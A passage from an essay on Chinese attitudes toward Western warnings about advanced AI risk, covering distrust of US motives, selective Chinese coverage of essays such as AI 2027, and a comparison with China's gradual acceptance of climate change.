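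There is stronger evidence of distrust of American motives. Several people told Labenz that Washington's treatment of Huawei was hypocritical because the United States had itself spied on allies. He also says the chip controls recall China's "century of humiliation", when foreign powers with better technology invaded the country and dictated terms to it. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed that democracies gain such an advantage in AI that their rivals would do better to accept their offer than to compete. Labenz imagines Chinese readers concluding that "they're trying to do it again". He isn't quoting anyone he met, but the official reaction to Amodei's September essay is consistent with that conclusion.

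Distrust better explains why people in China reject American proposals than what they think about the danger. But it can also affect their view of the danger, because someone who believes that a warning is a trick has less reason to examine the evidence behind it.

### How ideas travel

Western warnings have reached China despite distrust. AI Frontiers examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, including *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay of January 2026, and found that 85% took no position on the essay they described. A neutral summary shows only that the writer thought the essay worth reading, though AI Frontiers calls the coverage sympathetic. The audience was small by Chinese standards. A million readers would be less than 0.1% of the population, though they probably include many of the people who build AI.

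The Chinese versions often left out what the essays said about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays discuss it. The competition came up in 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* but only 18% of those on Amodei's essay. *AI 2027* tells the story of a race between the two countries, so the competition is hard to leave out of a summary. It is easier to cut from Amodei's essay. One financial news site translated nearly all of that essay, but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

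According to AI Frontiers, writers and editors probably made most of these cuts without orders. The originals are freely accessible in China, and some articles did discuss the passages on China. Audience interest may also have played a part, since readers of technology news may care more about the next model than about geopolitics.

The cuts may have helped the warnings spread, because an essay about the dangers of AI is safer to publish than one that calls the Party dangerous. But they also removed the part of Amodei's argument that Beijing would later object to. English-language readers get a selective picture too, since they mostly see the Chinese statements that safety organisations choose to translate. Each side therefore reads a version of the other's views that is easier to agree with, and may be surprised by their disagreements when negotiations begin.

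People also carry ideas between the Chinese and Western AI safety communities. Tse studied at Tsinghua, worked with an AI governance research centre at Oxford and advised OpenAI in about 2019 on releasing its early language models. He then helped BAAI write some of China's first AI ethics principles before founding Concordia AI. A Chinese and a Western safety group that agree may therefore have learned from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be. Labenz also reports that export controls have discouraged joint work on AI safety, and suggests that Washington clarify that its chip rules aren't meant to prevent it.

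### The parallel with climate change

In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese policymakers now sincerely believe in climate change, a danger that China first associated with foreign demands. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on emissions, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem. Some Chinese commentators went further and described a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back China's development, an accusation very similar to those made against Amodei.

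Chan traces the turning point to a 2006 report by twelve Chinese government agencies, which found after four years of study that climate change already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 China made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, and public denial of climate change faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that Beijing will take the large-scale risks of AI seriously when it sees them as a domestic problem, whether or not it believes superintelligence is imminent.

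The history supports only part of this. China accepted the danger without accepting other countries' terms. In 2007, after the report had come out, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. How much the report changed is also hard to know, because China was worried about its dependence on imported oil and gas at the same time. Chan replies that energy security alone wouldn't explain the effort to move away from coal, which China has plenty of, but China has also kept building coal-fired power stations.

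Climate change was also an easier case in two ways. Its damage was already visible in Chinese droughts, whereas no known AI accident in China has done comparable harm. And cutting emissions helped China build profitable industries in solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Some AI safety work could pay for itself because customers want reliable agents, but slowing down would not.

Time may be the biggest difference between climate change and AI. China took 18 years to get from helping to found the climate panel to publishing its own assessment, and another five to put clean technology at the centre of its economic plan. Even the four-year study took longer than the 32 months left in the faster version of the worked example on aligning agents, so a Chinese assessment of loss of control would have to be much quicker. China has a head start, because its scientists have been writing about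 the danger since at least 2021 and its state laboratories already test for it.
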